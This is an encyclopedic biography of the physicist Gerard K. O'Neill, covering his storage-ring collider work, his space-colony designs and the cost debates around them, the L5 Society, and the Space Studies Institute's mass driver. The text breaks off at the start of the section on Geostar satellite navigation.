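# Gerard K. O'Neill: physicist, space-colony advocate and forecaster

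## Education and the first colliding-beam experiments, 1944–1968

Gerard K. O'Neill (1927–1992) was an American physicist who taught at Princeton University and became publicly known for arguing that people could live in large rotating habitats in space. He joined the US Navy in 1944 and received his doctorate in 1954. In 1956 he proposed a way to make two beams of particles collide, and he and three colleagues then built a machine at Stanford University to show that it worked. He turned to space colonies in 1969 and published his first paper on them in 1974. In 1977 he founded the Space Studies Institute, a privately funded research organisation, and in 1981 he published *2081*, a forecast of life a century ahead. In 1983 he started Geostar, a company that aimed to sell satellite navigation. President Reagan appointed him to the National Commission on Space in 1985, and he was working on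 a high-speed ground transport system when he died, according to the *Los Angeles Times* obituary, *Gerard K. O'Neill; Space Futurist*. His colliding-beam work has the strongest evidence of these ventures because it produced a measurement.

The fullest short account of O'Neill's career is an obituary by the physicist Freeman Dyson, a close friend, published in *Physics Today* in February 1993. The Space Studies Institute reprints it as *Life of Gerard K. O'Neill*. Dyson traces the start of O'Neill's scientific education to the Navy, which trained him as a radar technician. O'Neill left the service in 1946, studied physics and mathematics at Swarthmore College until 1950, and then went to Cornell, where he wrote his thesis on how indium absorbs slow neutrons. Princeton hired him as an instructor in 1954. He became an assistant professor in 1956, an associate professor in 1959 and a full professor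 in 1965, and he retired from teaching in 1985. He was still very junior, two years past his doctorate, when he published the idea that established his reputation in physics.

### Why collide two beams

In the 1950s physicists made new particles by firing a beam at a stationary target. This wastes most of the beam's energy, because the products of the collision must carry away the incoming particle's momentum, and the energy of their forward motion is not available to make new particles. The energy that remains is called the centre-of-mass energy. For a beam particle of energy E striking a stationary particle of the same mass m, it is about √(2Emc²) when E is large, where mc² is the energy equivalent of the particle's mass. A beam with a hundred times more energy therefore provides only ten times more useful energy. When two particles of energy E meet head-on, their momenta cancel and the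 whole 2E is available.

Setting the two expressions equal shows that two colliding beams, each of energy E, match a single beam of energy 2E²/mc². For a proton, mc² is 0.938 GeV (billion electronvolts), so two 25 GeV proton beams match one beam of about 1,330 GeV. O'Neill's figure in 1956 was 1,340 GeV. The gain is far bigger for electrons, which are about 1,800 times lighter. Two 300 MeV (million electronvolt) electron beams match a single beam of about 350 GeV. The electron accelerator at Stanford reached 700 MeV at the time. Fired at stationary electrons, its beam would have yielded about 27 MeV of useful energy, compared with 600 MeV for the two colliding beams.

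Getting two beams to collide at a useful rate is difficult because a beam is mostly empty space. It puts hardly any targets in a particle's path compared with the enormous number of nuclei in a block of metal. Experimenters therefore have to pack many particles into each beam and send the beams through each other again and again.

### The 1956 proposal

O'Neill set out his answer in a two-page letter to *Physical Review*, *Storage-Ring Synchrotron* (1956), and in a paper for a symposium that year at CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva. The conference paper, *The Storage-Ring Synchrotron*, describes an ordinary synchrotron that accelerates protons and two separate rings that store them. At the peak of each cycle, operators extract the beam and steer it into one of the rings, alternating between them. The rings share one straight section, where the beams cross. Since the rings only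 hold particles already at full energy, their magnets can be small, made of solid iron and run at a constant field. For the 3 GeV synchrotron that Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania were planning, O'Neill estimated that a pair of rings would weigh 170 tons, against 350 for the synchrotron's magnet, and would add 20% to the cost. The collisions would be equivalent to those of a 31 GeV machine.

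Getting the protons into the rings was the hard part. A magnet at the ring's outer edge, the inflector, would bend them in, but a proton that kept to the same path would hit the inflector on a later turn. O'Neill proposed a set of foils, thick at the outside and tapering to nothing further in. Each proton would lose a few MeV in the foils, its orbit would shrink, and it would clear the inflector. He recognized that the foils also made the protons swing more widely from side to side, and that a taper damping one kind of oscillation amplified another. He had used an analogue computer to find one combination of foils that should damp both, at least over a certain range.

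Burton Richter, who joined O'Neill's team and later shared a Nobel Prize for work on another collider, wrote in *The Rise of Colliding Beams* (1992) that others soon proved the foil scheme impossible. Sessler explains in *The Development of Colliders* (1997) that tapered foils were sound in principle but scattered the beam too much in practice.

The foils' failure contradicts Dyson's claim about O'Neill that "Not one of his inventions failed for technical reasons." Dyson also wrote of the 1956 letter that "almost everything in it is right". That is true of the layout, with its separate accelerator, two cheap rings and shared crossing point, and the layout is what mattered in the long run. Dyson acknowledged one serious mistake in the letter, which was that O'Neill expected a ring to hold its beam for a few seconds, when later rings managed hours. O'Neill had revised that expectation within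 three years, when his group was designing electron rings to store a beam for about a day.

A brief remark in the conference paper rescued the scheme. It suggested that electrons might be easier to capture because of their "natural beam damping". An electron loses energy as light when a magnet bends its path. A radio-frequency cavity in the ring replaces the lost energy, but only along the direction of travel, so the sideways swings die away. At 500 MeV they shrink with a characteristic time of about a hundredth of a second. The operators can therefore inject a bunch of electrons to one side, wait for it to settle onto the central orbit, and add the next bunch to it. Protons of these energies radiate almost nothing, so they never settle. Richter (1984), in *An Informal History of SLAC*, recalled that O'Neill came to Stanford in 1957 with this idea.

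### The rings at Stanford

Wolfgang Panofsky, who directed Stanford's High-Energy Physics Laboratory, liked the plan and persuaded the Office of Naval Research to pay $800,000 for it in December 1958. Richter says this was the most the office had ever given to a single experiment. The team consisted of O'Neill, Richter, the Stanford physicist Carl Barber and Bernard Gittelman, who was finishing a doctorate at MIT when O'Neill recruited him. One chief mechanical engineer and four technicians worked with them. Princeton took on the pulsed inflectors, the radio-frequency equipment and the vacuum system, while Stanford handled the building, the detectors and all the magnets with a constant field.

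The group wanted to test quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how charged particles interact with light and with each other. The theory treats the electron as a point with no size and gets its answers by subtracting one infinite quantity from another, which made some physicists suspect that it must fail at short enough distances. *An Experiment on the Limits of Quantum Electrodynamics* (Barber, Richter and colleagues, 1959), which O'Neill co-wrote, proposed looking for this failure by scattering electrons off electrons. If the theory broke down, the number of electrons flying off at each angle would differ from the prediction. The design called for two rings, each 12 metres in circumference, touching in a figure of eight, with 500 MeV electrons in both. The group hoped to start testing the apparatus early in 1960.

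They started in October 1961 and stored their first beam on 28 March 1962. The first fault to appear was a violent rise in pressure whenever electrons circulated, which O'Neill described in *Storage-Ring Work at Stanford*, a progress report from the summer of 1963. A beam of 30 milliamperes at 300 MeV raised the chamber pressure 300-fold. Light from the electrons was driving gas out of the supposedly clean system, and O'Neill guessed that the light knocked electrons from the walls and that these broke up traces of pump oil. The group got rid of the oil pumps, cleaned the chamber and baked it again. The second fault was a vertical instability that set in when the beam became dense. Each passage of the beam left an electrical after-effect in the chamber wall that was still there when the beam returned 40 billionths of a second later. Extra magnets called octupoles cured the instability. The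 third fault was that the two beams swung out of step and partly missed each other. The group fixed this by giving the rings slightly different focusing.

The team never removed one limit on beam intensity. Each beam disturbs the other as they cross, and above a certain intensity the disturbance ruins both. The team's calculation of this limit was wrong and much too high, but they had arbitrarily divided it by ten for safety, and the reduced figure turned out to be close to the true one. Richter noted in 1992 that modern electron colliders had nearly the same limit.

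Richard Wilson reports in *Experimental Checks of Quantum Electrodynamics*, a review from about 1966, that the group analysed 400 scattered pairs at angles between 40 and 90 degrees and compared the numbers at different angles, without measuring an absolute rate. The results agreed with quantum electrodynamics. Richter gave 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ centimetres as an upper limit on the electron's size. Wilson gave a momentum of at least 0.8 GeV/c below which no deviation from the theory appears, which converts to about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ centimetres and so agrees with Richter's limit. Dyson's "of the order of" 10⁻¹⁴ rounds this down. A proton's radius is roughly 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ centimetres, so the experiment showed that electrons behave as points at distances well inside a proton. The beams ran at 300 MeV each, short of the 500 MeV in the design.

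In 1967 the group ran a last short search for muons, heavier relatives of the electron, and in 1968 they shut down the rings. Richter judged that the machine had contributed mainly to accelerator physics, and that people would have remembered it differently only if the theory had failed.

### Who was first

Others proposed colliding beams before O'Neill, so the *Los Angeles Times* oversimplified when it wrote that he "invented the storage ring principle for colliding particle beams". The Norwegian engineer Rolf Widerøe had the idea in 1943 and obtained a German patent in 1953, but he did not explain how to fill such a machine or bring its beams together, and hardly anyone saw the patent. Early in 1956 Donald Kerst and his colleagues at the Midwestern Universities Research Association (MURA) published the first serious case for a collider in *Physical Review*, calculating that two 21.6 GeV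 accelerators would equal one of 1,000 GeV. O'Neill cited them, and his own letter appeared some 800 pages later in the same volume.

O'Neill's own contribution was to propose storing the beams in rings separate from the accelerator, though in his conference paper he acknowledged at least three independent proposals of this kind, including his. Sessler calls storage rings a MURA idea and names Kerst, Gersh Budker of Novosibirsk and Bruno Touschek of Frascati as the men who started colliders, leaving O'Neill out. Sessler had worked with the MURA group and Richter with O'Neill, so neither is neutral. O'Neill's acknowledgement that several people had the idea in the same months seems the best guide, because he wrote it at the time and against his own interest. He was the one who took the idea to Stanford and got it built.

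Three groups were building colliders by 1960. Shiltsev (2013), in *The first colliders*, gives most of the dates needed to compare them.

| Machine | Beams | First stored beam | First collisions | First results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdA, Frascati and later Orsay | Electrons and positrons, up to 250 MeV each | February 1961 | Runs of December 1963 to April 1964 | Accelerator physics only |
| VEP-1, Novosibirsk | Electrons, up to 160 MeV each | 1963 | May 1964 | From 1965 |
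| Princeton-Stanford | Electrons, designed for 500 MeV each | March 1962 | Announced March 1965 | Published 1966 |

Documents written at the time fit Dyson's date of 1965 for the Stanford experiment proper, not Richter's date of 1963. Richter recalled "preliminary results" on electron scattering in July 1963, and in later histories he dated the first physics results to that year. But O'Neill reported to a summer study held that June and July that the rings were out of action after a water leak and due to restart in September. He forecast the counting rate but gave no counts. In 1965 Gittelman announced in *Recent Developments on the Stanford 500 MeV Electron Storage Rings* that the group had detected scattering at large angles and that the rings were "now adequate to proceed" with the test. Richter may have been thinking of an early glimpse of scattering.

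The Stanford rings built by O'Neill's group were not the first collider, but they may have been the first to produce particle-physics results. The Italian ring AdA stored a beam thirteen months before they did, and Pancheri and Bonolis (2018), in *Bruno Touschek with AdA in Orsay*, credit AdA's Franco-Italian team with the first direct observation of electrons colliding with positrons, their antimatter counterparts. Physicists at Novosibirsk observed collisions between electrons ten months before the Stanford group announced theirs. Trilling (1979), in *Impact of Storage Rings on Elementary Particle Physics*, believed that the Stanford rings' 1965 tests were the earliest particle-physics results from any storage ring, but he qualified this with "as far as I know", and Shiltsev dates the first Soviet measurements to the same year.

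Richter called AdA "a scientific curiosity that contributed little of significance" to colliders. Bonolis and Pancheri, in *Bruno Touschek* (2011), find this too dismissive, and O'Neill's report supports their view. AdA held so few particles that its collision rate was about a two-thousandth of Stanford's, too low for an experiment like O'Neill's. Yet in 1963 O'Neill called the two machines complementary. AdA's excellent vacuum had revealed what is now called the Touschek effect, in which electrons within a single bunch knock each other out of the beam, and he used the loss rates measured at Orsay to predict how his own rings would perform.

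Budker had planned a pair of 500 MeV rings, but according to Shiltsev he gave them up when Panofsky announced the Princeton-Stanford project in 1958, and put all his effort into the smaller VEP-1. The proton collider that O'Neill had wanted from the start took longer. According to Richter (2014), in *High Energy Colliding Beams; What Is Their Future?*, CERN began building one in 1966 and saw its first collisions in 1971. He writes that the lessons from the electron rings helped, but that years of separate work on how to inject and stack protons mattered more. In 1968 O'Neill made one more proposal in the field, which was to tune an electron-positron ring to 1,020 MeV, where collisions would produce large numbers of short-lived particles called kaons. Dyson wrote a quarter of a century later that physicists had only recently begun to take it seriously.

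## The case for space colonies and the movement it started, 1969–1981

In 1967, before he had written anything about living in space, O'Neill applied to become a NASA astronaut. He got as far as the medical tests for finalists, where he shared a room with a young astronomer named Brian O'Leary. NASA selected O'Leary but not O'Neill. Michaud (1986) writes in *Reaching for the High Frontier*, a history of the American pro-space movement, that the rejection crushed O'Neill and that he then pursued his interest another way.

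O'Neill's work on space colonies began with his teaching. In the autumn of 1969 it was his turn to run Princeton's large freshman physics course, and he worried that good students felt defensive about studying science. He set up a weekly seminar for six or eight of the strongest and asked them whether the surface of a planet was the right place for an expanding technological civilization. According to Heppenheimer (1977), in *Colonies in Space*, the students had time for little more than library research. They were able to work out that a rotating vessel full of air could be up to several miles across. They also estimated that the Moon and the asteroids held enough material to build more than a thousand times the Earth's land area.

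O'Neill kept working on his calculations in his spare time, but for years he failed to publish an article on the subject in a refereed journal. O'Leary, who had left the astronaut corps after a year, arranged his first public lecture on space colonies in 1972. Early in 1974 O'Neill sought money for a small meeting, and the Point Foundation, run by the publishers of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, gave him $600. The foundation insisted on paying through Princeton, so the university's press office announced the grant, and Walter Sullivan of the *New York Times* came to the meeting in May. Only ten or fifteen people had gathered to look for a fatal flaw in the idea. Sullivan's story ran on the front page with a headline reporting that scientists hailed the colonies as "feasible now". In September *Physics Today*, a general magazine for physicists, published O'Neill's article.

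### The design

In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) began with what residents would want: normal gravity, sunlight, day and night, and surroundings that looked like Earth. Spin provides the gravity. A person standing on the inside wall of a rotating cylinder travels in a circle because the wall pushes them inward, and this push feels like weight. For a cylinder of radius R that turns once in time T, the acceleration at the wall is 4π²R/T². Setting this equal to Earth's gravity, g, gives T = 2π√(R/g). The largest cylinder in the article has a radius of 3,200 metres, so it must turn once about every 114 seconds, and its wall moves at about 180 metres a second. Smaller cylinders have to turn more often, about every 20 seconds at a radius of 100 metres.

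The cylinder's wall must hold in the air, carry the soil and support its own weight. O'Neill assumed soil 1.5 metres deep and steel cables of a quality available in the 1920s. He called his figure for the stress on the steel conservative, though it was about twice what bridge builders of that decade normally allowed. At a radius of 3,200 metres, the steel hoops would use about a quarter of their strength to support their own weight. At the bridge builders' lower stress they would use nearly half, so the cylinder would need a much heavier wall but could still hold together. This is the firmest part of the proposal because ordinary structural mechanics is enough to check it.

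Strips of land would alternate with strips of window along the cylinder's length. Flat mirrors of aluminium foil outside the windows would reflect sunlight in, and tilting them would produce day, night and seasons. This requires the cylinder's axis to point at the Sun at all times, so the axis must turn through a full circle every year. A spinning cylinder is a gyroscope and resists being turned. O'Neill therefore proposed building the cylinders in pairs, joined by a cable and a tower and spinning in opposite directions. Their angular momenta cancel, so the two can push against each other to follow the Sun without rockets. Farms would occupy a ring of small separate cylinders, each with its own climate.

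Others had imagined space colonies long before O'Neill. The Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky described dwellings in orbit for millions of people early in the century, the British scientist J. D. Bernal proposed inhabited spheres in 1929, and by 1963 the American writer Dandridge Cole had outlined a cylindrical colony much like O'Neill's. Michaud thinks O'Neill was unaware of these ideas when he began. Freeman Dyson later told him about earlier work, and O'Neill acknowledged Tsiolkovsky in the 1974 article. O'Neill's own contribution was to work out the structure, find a cheap source of material and estimate the cost.

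O'Neill planned to get 98% of the first colony's mass from lunar soil, including the oxygen in the colony's water, because bringing a kilogram to open space from the Moon takes less than 5% of the energy needed to bring it from Earth. An electromagnetic track on the Moon would throw a nine-kilogram load into space every second. He assumed the track would run a quarter of the time for six years, which comes to about 426,000 tons, short of the 490,000 he needed.

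O'Neill proposed building at L5, a point on the Moon's orbit 60 degrees behind the Moon. George Hazelrigg, an engineer at Princeton, had suggested L5 and L4, the matching point ahead of the Moon, because objects can stay in stable orbits near either one. Both points get sunlight almost all the time.

### The price of the first colony

The first colony would be a pair of cylinders one kilometre long and 100 metres in radius, far smaller than those in the illustrations. The pair would have a mass of 500,000 tons. Two thousand workers would build the colony and 10,000 people would live in it, with 1988 as the earliest date. O'Neill put the cost at $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, slightly less than the $33 billion of the Apollo Moon programme. He wrote that in his first estimates he had aimed to keep to Apollo's cost.

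Transport accounts for $17.3 billion of the total. O'Neill assumed $425 a pound for freight from Earth to L5, and $1,000 a pound for freight to the Moon and for passengers. Engineers at the May meeting had estimated $190 to $400 a pound for freight to L5, using reusable rockets with the engines then under development for the Space Shuttle, but no such rocket existed. O'Neill's transport estimate also depended on sending only 10,000 tons from Earth, so either a higher price per pound or more cargo would raise it.

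O'Neill's list of what to bring was short, and when he compared estimates for Congress a year later, he called his own "Spartan". It assumed no crew rotation, little resupply, an atmosphere without nitrogen, and power plants that weighed a tenth as much for their output as NASA's engineers assumed.

### Power satellites and the 1975 summer study

A colony also needed a product to sell. In 1968 the engineer Peter Glaser had proposed the solar power satellite, a large collector in orbit that would turn sunlight into electricity and beam it to Earth as microwaves. Jesco von Puttkamer, a NASA planner, believed he had suggested it to O'Neill as something for the colonists to sell, but O'Neill remembered hearing of it at a briefing by Glaser. The oil crisis of 1973–74 had made energy a national worry. As PRC's *A Survey of SPS* (1976) observes, O'Neill's case shifted from relieving population growth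 to supplying energy.

O'Neill made the new argument to a House subcommittee in July 1975 and in the journal *Science* that December. In *Space Colonization and Energy Supply to Earth* (O'Neill, 1975), he told the subcommittee that one satellite design launched from Earth would pay only if it weighed 5 kilograms per kilowatt and reached orbit for $77 a kilogram. A satellite made of lunar material could pay even if it weighed two or three times as much for the same output and its few parts from Earth cost $940 a kilogram to lift.

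In his main scenario, each colony would produce two satellites a year and a copy of itself every two years, until there were sixteen colonies. The benefits would be 2.7 times the costs at 10% interest, but at 13% they would barely exceed the costs. He told the subcommittee that stretching out the schedule would be disastrous. The astronomer Carl Sagan testified after him and called the engineering "perfectly well worked out".

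That summer a group at Stanford University and NASA's Ames Research Center spent ten weeks designing a system for colonizing space. NASA lists nineteen professors among them, along with students and volunteers. One of the students, the Harvard economist Mark Hopkins, recalled in Vice's *How NASA Developed the Psychedelic Blueprints for the First Cities in Space* that more than half began as sceptics and that nearly everyone ended up convinced the colonies were technically feasible. However, their assignment was to produce a design, not to try to show that colonizing space was impossible.

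They still found two serious problems with O'Neill's first colony. His small cylinders would turn about three times a minute, and Larry Winkler, who studied what people could tolerate, concluded that anything above one turn a minute could make them sick. By the formula above, one turn a minute requires a radius of about 895 metres. A cylinder that wide would be enormous, so the group chose a wheel more than a mile across, with people living inside the rim, which became known as the Stanford torus. The other problem was radiation. O'Neill had relied on air, soil and steel to stop cosmic rays, but the torus needed a shield of 10 million tons around a structure of 500,000 tons. The shield could be made of lunar soil and slag, but the Moon would have to supply some twenty times more material than in the 1974 plan.

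The group announced a cost of about $100 billion in August 1975. In its final report, which Richard Johnson and Charles Holbrow edited for NASA in 1977, the chapter *Building the Colony and Making It Prosper* puts the total at $190.8 billion, including $114.3 billion for transport, and finds that power satellites would earn back 1.02 times the cost at 10% interest. An improved shuttle, begun early in the programme, would cut the cost of the first colony to $112.7 billion and raise the ratio to 1.3. Hopkins, in *A Preliminary Cost Benefit Analysis of Space Colonization*, estimated a cost of $111.5 billion and the same ratio. The lower figures seem to depend on a better rocket, although O'Neill had told Congress that none was needed. Hopkins thought his results "too uncertain" to justify spending several billion dollars the next year and recommended further study.

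| Estimate | First colony, in 1975 dollars | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill, 1974 figure as he restated it | $33 billion | No crew rotation, no nitrogen, little resupply |
| NASA Marshall, January 1975 | $200 billion | New launchers, nitrogen, frequent crew rotation |
| NASA Marshall, April 1975 | $140 billion | As above, without the costliest launchers |
| O'Neill to Congress, July 1975 | $50–150 billion | A range around the estimates above |
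| Hopkins, January 1976 | $111.5 billion | Mostly summer-study data |
| *Building the Colony and Making It Prosper*, 1977 | $190.8 billion | Heavy shield, 20% overhead |

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center later raised its estimate to $260 billion, which PRC considered the most comprehensive available. An MIT study group priced its design at $64.5 billion in *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, but the government's standard 10% annual surcharge added $83.2 billion. Estimates from competent people differed so much that none could support a decision to build.

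### The book and the L5 Society

O'Neill's book *The High Frontier* described daily life in the colonies and was translated into eight languages. Libraries date it to 1976, the year on its title page, but Michaud reports that it came out one day after the Carter administration took office, which would be 21 January 1977. Don Davis's paintings of the colony interiors, one of which showed a suspension bridge like those of San Francisco Bay, probably persuaded as many people as the calculations did.

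The L5 Society, whose slogan was "L5 by '95", formed in 1975 to promote O'Neill's ideas. Keith and Carolyn Henson, a couple from Tucson who had spoken about farming in space at his second Princeton conference, were central to the society. Keith alone made at least 500 photocopies of the *Physics Today* article. Members paid $20 a year, or $10 for students, and received a monthly newsletter.

Stewart Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, also took up the cause and brought in readers who disliked most big technology. Many of them saw the colonies as an escape from the limits to growth that forecasters had predicted in 1972. According to ScienceBlogs' *High, Higher, Highest Frontiers* (2011), the State Department forbade its staff to use "space colony" because of colonialism's bad reputation, and the government adopted "space settlement" instead.

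It is hard to tell how far the enthusiasm spread. O'Neill (1976), in *Space Colonies*, reported that his mail ran 100 to 1 in favour, but most people who write to a scientist about his idea like it. He also cited a telephone survey in Tucson, run by volunteers who had just spent a week publicizing the project there. In the survey, 45% of residents had heard of the project, and two-thirds of those approved.

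### Objections and replies

The first objections came from engineers and scientists. Bernard Oliver, a vice-president of Hewlett-Packard, sent a detailed critique, which O'Neill and Albert Hibbs of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory answered. In September 1975 *Physics Today* printed letters from Nelson, Biddle and two other readers, under the title *Colonies in space*, along with O'Neill's response. Heppenheimer, who had joined the effort himself, thought the critics' most important questions had good answers, but he also writes that the letters made O'Neill calculate many things that until then he had only suspected would work. Yet O'Neill had told readers in his 1974 article that its key statements rested on known facts and checkable calculations.

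Other critics disliked the whole enterprise. The historian Lewis Mumford called space colonies "technological disguises for infantile fantasies" and saw them as a symptom of the culture that had built nuclear weapons. O'Neill usually answered charges of utopianism by saying that he was offering the opposite of a utopia, since nobody would tell the colonists how to live. This does not address Mumford's objection, which was to the society that would want to build the colonies.

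In *The Futurist* in 1977, the physicist Paul Csonka predicted that colonies would be undemocratic and would fight each other, and that many could become prison islands. He wanted a moratorium on large-scale colonization until there was a world government. O'Neill had argued in 1974 that colonies might reduce war, because nations fight over land and space offers plenty of it, and because a treaty already banned nuclear weapons from space. He argued this with some hesitation, admitting that the worst wars of conquest had not really been about territory. Neither man had much evidence, and they disagreed more about isolation than about war. O'Neill liked the idea that a community of 200,000 could keep its own culture and have little to do with anyone else, but Csonka expected such isolation to lead to abuses.

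### The loss of government support

O'Neill never had much public money. NASA's first grant was $25,000 for six months. In 1975 he told Congress that $500,000 to $1 million would keep research moving at full speed for the next year. Ames hosted further summer studies in 1976 and 1977. *1976 Summer Study* (Vajk, 1976) describes a redesigned lunar launcher that would throw 600,000 tons a year, more than the mass of the 1974 colony. O'Leary, who had joined O'Neill at Princeton, regarded the 1977 study as the high point and told Michaud that after 1977 "the bottom began to fall out."

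The Carter administration gave space a low priority. Later in 1977, after the television programme *60 Minutes* reported on O'Neill, Senator William Proxmire attacked the idea. Michaud quotes him as saying "Not one cent for this nutty fantasy", though a more familiar version is "not a penny". Heppenheimer thought the attack hurt O'Neill's chances of more NASA funding. In October 1978 the White House declared that a space project on Apollo's scale was neither feasible nor necessary. NASA's support for private research on space manufacturing ended in September 1979.

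That left the power satellite, which NASA and the Department of Energy had been studying together since 1977. Advocates of small-scale solar power objected to another centralized bureaucracy, others feared the microwave beam would harm living things, and Hazelrigg blamed the fusion lobby and the large energy companies for its difficulties. A bill to spend $25 million on further work passed the House but failed in the Senate. In January 1980 the administration removed the satellites from its budget, and a House committee blocked an attempt to restore $5.5 million. In 1981 the National Academy of Sciences advised against funding their development for the next ten years. Hazelrigg said that O'Neill "hung himself" on the power satellite. The colonies were supposed to pay for themselves through the satellites, so they lost their economic case when the satellite funding ended.

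The Shuttle first flew in 1981, too late to have caused this defeat, but it made a revival much harder. The summer study had assumed it would carry 30 tons for $440 a kilogram, or about $13 million a flight. Real flights cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In *How one scientist's wide-eyed dream of giant space cities was crushed by reality*, the science journalist Keith Cooper contrasts the hundreds of flights a year originally planned with the 135 the Shuttles made in thirty years. O'Neill did not give up on the satellites. In *The World's Energy Future [Still] Belongs in Space* (1992), he presented them as an answer to greenhouse gases and named the cost of lifting material from Earth as the main obstacle.

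### Later judgments and successors

Cooper concludes that nothing about the colonies is physically impossible, but that O'Neill was too confident about technology that remains untested. He thinks a working biosphere is perhaps the hardest part, because soil on Earth took millions of years to develop. O'Neill's article had treated farming in space as easier than farming on Earth. Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona that eight people entered in 1991 for two years, supports Cooper's view. It failed to produce enough oxygen, water or food for them, as Scoles (2023) recalls in *Why we'll never live in space*.

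Cooper also doubts that colonies could relieve overpopulation, since moving tens of millions of people would barely reduce a population of more than eight billion. O'Neill would reply that colonies multiply. His 1974 calculation had them doubling every six years from about 2014, so that emigration could overtake population growth by about 2050, but nobody has built the first colony that this schedule required.

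The designs have lasted better as images. In October 2026, Killscreen's *Damjan Jovanovic Builds Atlas of NASA's 1970s Space Colonies* reported on a free browser atlas where visitors can explore cutaway models of five of the habitats.

The National Space Society, formed in 1987 by a merger that included the L5 Society, still promotes space settlement. One proposal on its site, *Space Settlement on the Fast Track*, differs drastically from O'Neill's plan. It describes a habitat for 500 people in low orbit above the equator, where radiation is weak enough that it would need little or no shielding. In contrast to the summer study's caution about spin, the habitat would rotate up to four times a minute, because residents are expected to adapt within hours or days. It would need about 17 tons of material per person, or some 8,500 tons in total, which is less than O'Neill planned to send from Earth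 for his first colony. Rockets could therefore carry everything up without a lunar mine, although the proposal relies on optimistic prices for SpaceX's Starship.

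## Prototypes and companies: the Space Studies Institute, the mass driver and Geostar

By 1977 O'Neill could see that NASA's support might not last, and he wanted money that did not depend on who held office in Washington. He asked private donors to pay for a non-profit research corporation, the Space Studies Institute (SSI). According to SSI's *History*, two gifts totalling nearly $100,000 launched it at the end of that year. This was between a tenth and a fifth of what he had told Congress he needed for a year of research at full speed.

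The institute opened early in 1978 with one administrative employee, in a small windowless office that Princeton's physics department provided. Its core supporters, the Senior Associates, each promised a yearly gift for five years, starting at $100. O'Neill could ask for support from the readers of his newsletters, which he had been sending to a growing mailing list since January 1975. Michaud reports that he was still typing them himself in 1977.

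Dyson wrote in his obituary of O'Neill that the institute was also meant to prove that small private groups could develop the tools of space exploration far more cheaply and quickly than governments. The institute's record only partly supports this. It built working hardware on a small budget, but NASA and Princeton shared the cost of its first launcher. It also paid for the design of a small probe to look for water at the Moon's poles. The probe became Lunar Prospector, which NASA flew in 1998.

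Several other projects dealt with what builders could make from lunar soil. Robert Waldron devised a way to separate raw soil into its chemical components and purify them. The institute also worked with McDonnell Douglas and Alcoa/Goldsworthy on a building material of glass fibres set in glass, which would be bonded using heat from a solar collector. Studies it sponsored in 1985 and 1989 found that power satellites could be made from materials from beyond the Earth. But all of this depended on getting the soil off the Moon cheaply, so the institute began with the mass driver.

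### The mass driver

In the early spring of 1974, O'Neill came up with his version of the mass driver, the lunar launch track in his plan of that year. He told Michaud that his inspiration came from an article in *Scientific American* and from the magnetic levitation work of Henry Kolm, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Arthur C. Clarke had already put an electromagnetic launcher on the Moon in a novel of the early 1950s.

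The mass driver is a long row of coils. The load rides in a carrier called a bucket, which has its own coil and so acts as a magnet. A controller switches on the coil just ahead of the bucket, and that coil pulls the bucket forward. When the bucket reaches the middle of the coil, the controller cuts the current, because the coil would otherwise start pulling the bucket back. The next coil takes over. At the end of the track, the bucket brakes, the load flies on, and the bucket goes back for another load. The machine runs on electricity and uses no rocket fuel.

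O'Neill spent the academic year 1976–77 at MIT, where he, Kolm and a group of student volunteers built the first model. It was about 2.5 metres long, with car batteries for power and copper plumbing pipes for rails, and its coils only pushed the bucket from behind. The bucket reached an acceleration of 33 g, or 33 times Earth's gravity. If it accelerated at that rate along the whole track, it would leave at about 40 metres a second, a sixtieth of the 2,400 metres a second needed to escape the Moon.

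The institute built its next model in a Princeton physics laboratory. Each coil pulled the bucket in, and then its current reversed and pushed the bucket out the other side. In the third model the coils only pulled, and the acceleration rose to 1,800 g.

A load that accelerates from rest at a constant rate a reaches speed v after a distance of v²/2a. The table applies this formula to a speed of 2,400 metres a second and the nine-kilogram loads of O'Neill's 1974 plan.

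| Acceleration | Track length | Time on the track | Average power per load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 m/s², or 29 g (1974 design) | 10 km | 8.3 seconds | 3 megawatts |
| 33 g (MIT model) | 8.9 km | 7.4 seconds | 3.5 megawatts |
| 1,800 g (third model) | 160 metres | 0.14 seconds | 190 megawatts |

The lengths exclude the track that brakes the bucket, and the power figures exclude the bucket's mass and any electrical losses. Even the MIT model exceeded the acceleration that the 1974 design required. The later models suggested that the machine could be much shorter, and so easier to send to the Moon. But the coils would have to deliver the same energy in about a sixtieth of the time, and a nine-kilogram load would press on its bucket as hard as 16 tons would on Earth.

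The 1,800 g that the institute's history cites as proof of the "very high speeds achieved" is an acceleration. Over one metre of track, it produces a speed of only about 190 metres a second. The 160-metre launcher is therefore an extrapolation, which assumes that the coils could keep up the same pull on a bucket moving more than ten times faster, with less than a tenth of the time to switch each one.

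A bench model also leaves most of the job untested. O'Neill's 1974 schedule called for about 47 million launches in six years, and a few laboratory shots show little about how coils and switches would wear. The aim would have to be extremely accurate. Leaving gravity aside, a load with a sideways error of one centimetre a second would be nearly 900 metres off course after a day, and the trip to L5 would take longer than that. Something would then have to catch the loads, and Heppenheimer proposed a large cone for this in 1978. People or machines would also have to assemble the track on the Moon, supply it with power and keep the dust out.

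The idea still attracts attention. *Les catapultes lunaires* (June 2026), a French news item, covered a report by the American Foreign Policy Council on lunar mass drivers as a technology with both civilian and military uses. The military use is a concern because a machine that can throw cargo accurately into space could also throw it at a target.

### How Geostar would find a position

O'Neill's largest commercial venture was a satellite navigation service for customers on Earth. He was a pilot, and the idea for it came partly from other pilots. Carney, in *You Have To Believe We Are Magic*, quotes an obituary of John L. Baker, a former president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which credits Baker with seeing that satellites could replace ground beacons and with seeking out O'Neill to develop the idea. O'Neill was working on a patent in 1980 and received it in 1982.

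*Geostar* (O'Neill, 1986), which *Space Solar Power Review* reprinted from an aviation bulletin, describes a system with three parts: a ground station with a large computer, at least two satellites that stay above fixed points on the equator, and small radio units that people carry or mount in vehicles. The satellites only relay signals.

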